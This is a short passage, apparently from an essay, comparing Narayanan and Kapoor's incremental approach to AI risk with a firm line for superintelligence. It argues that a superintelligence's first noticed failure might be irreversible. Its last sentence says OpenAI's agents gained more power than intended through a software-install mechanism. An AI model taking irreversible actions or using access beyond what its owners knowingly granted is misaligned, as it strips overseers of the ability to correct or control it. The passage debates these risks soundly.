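The choice between the two depends largely on whether small failures that people notice and survive will come before serious ones. That has been true of most technologies and of AI so far, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor's approach for today's systems. With a superintelligence, the first failure that people notice might be one they can't reverse, which would make the case for a firm line much stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that sensible owners would never give an AI that much power. But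 owners can withhold only the power they know about, and OpenAI gave its agents more than it realised when it set up a way for them to install software.
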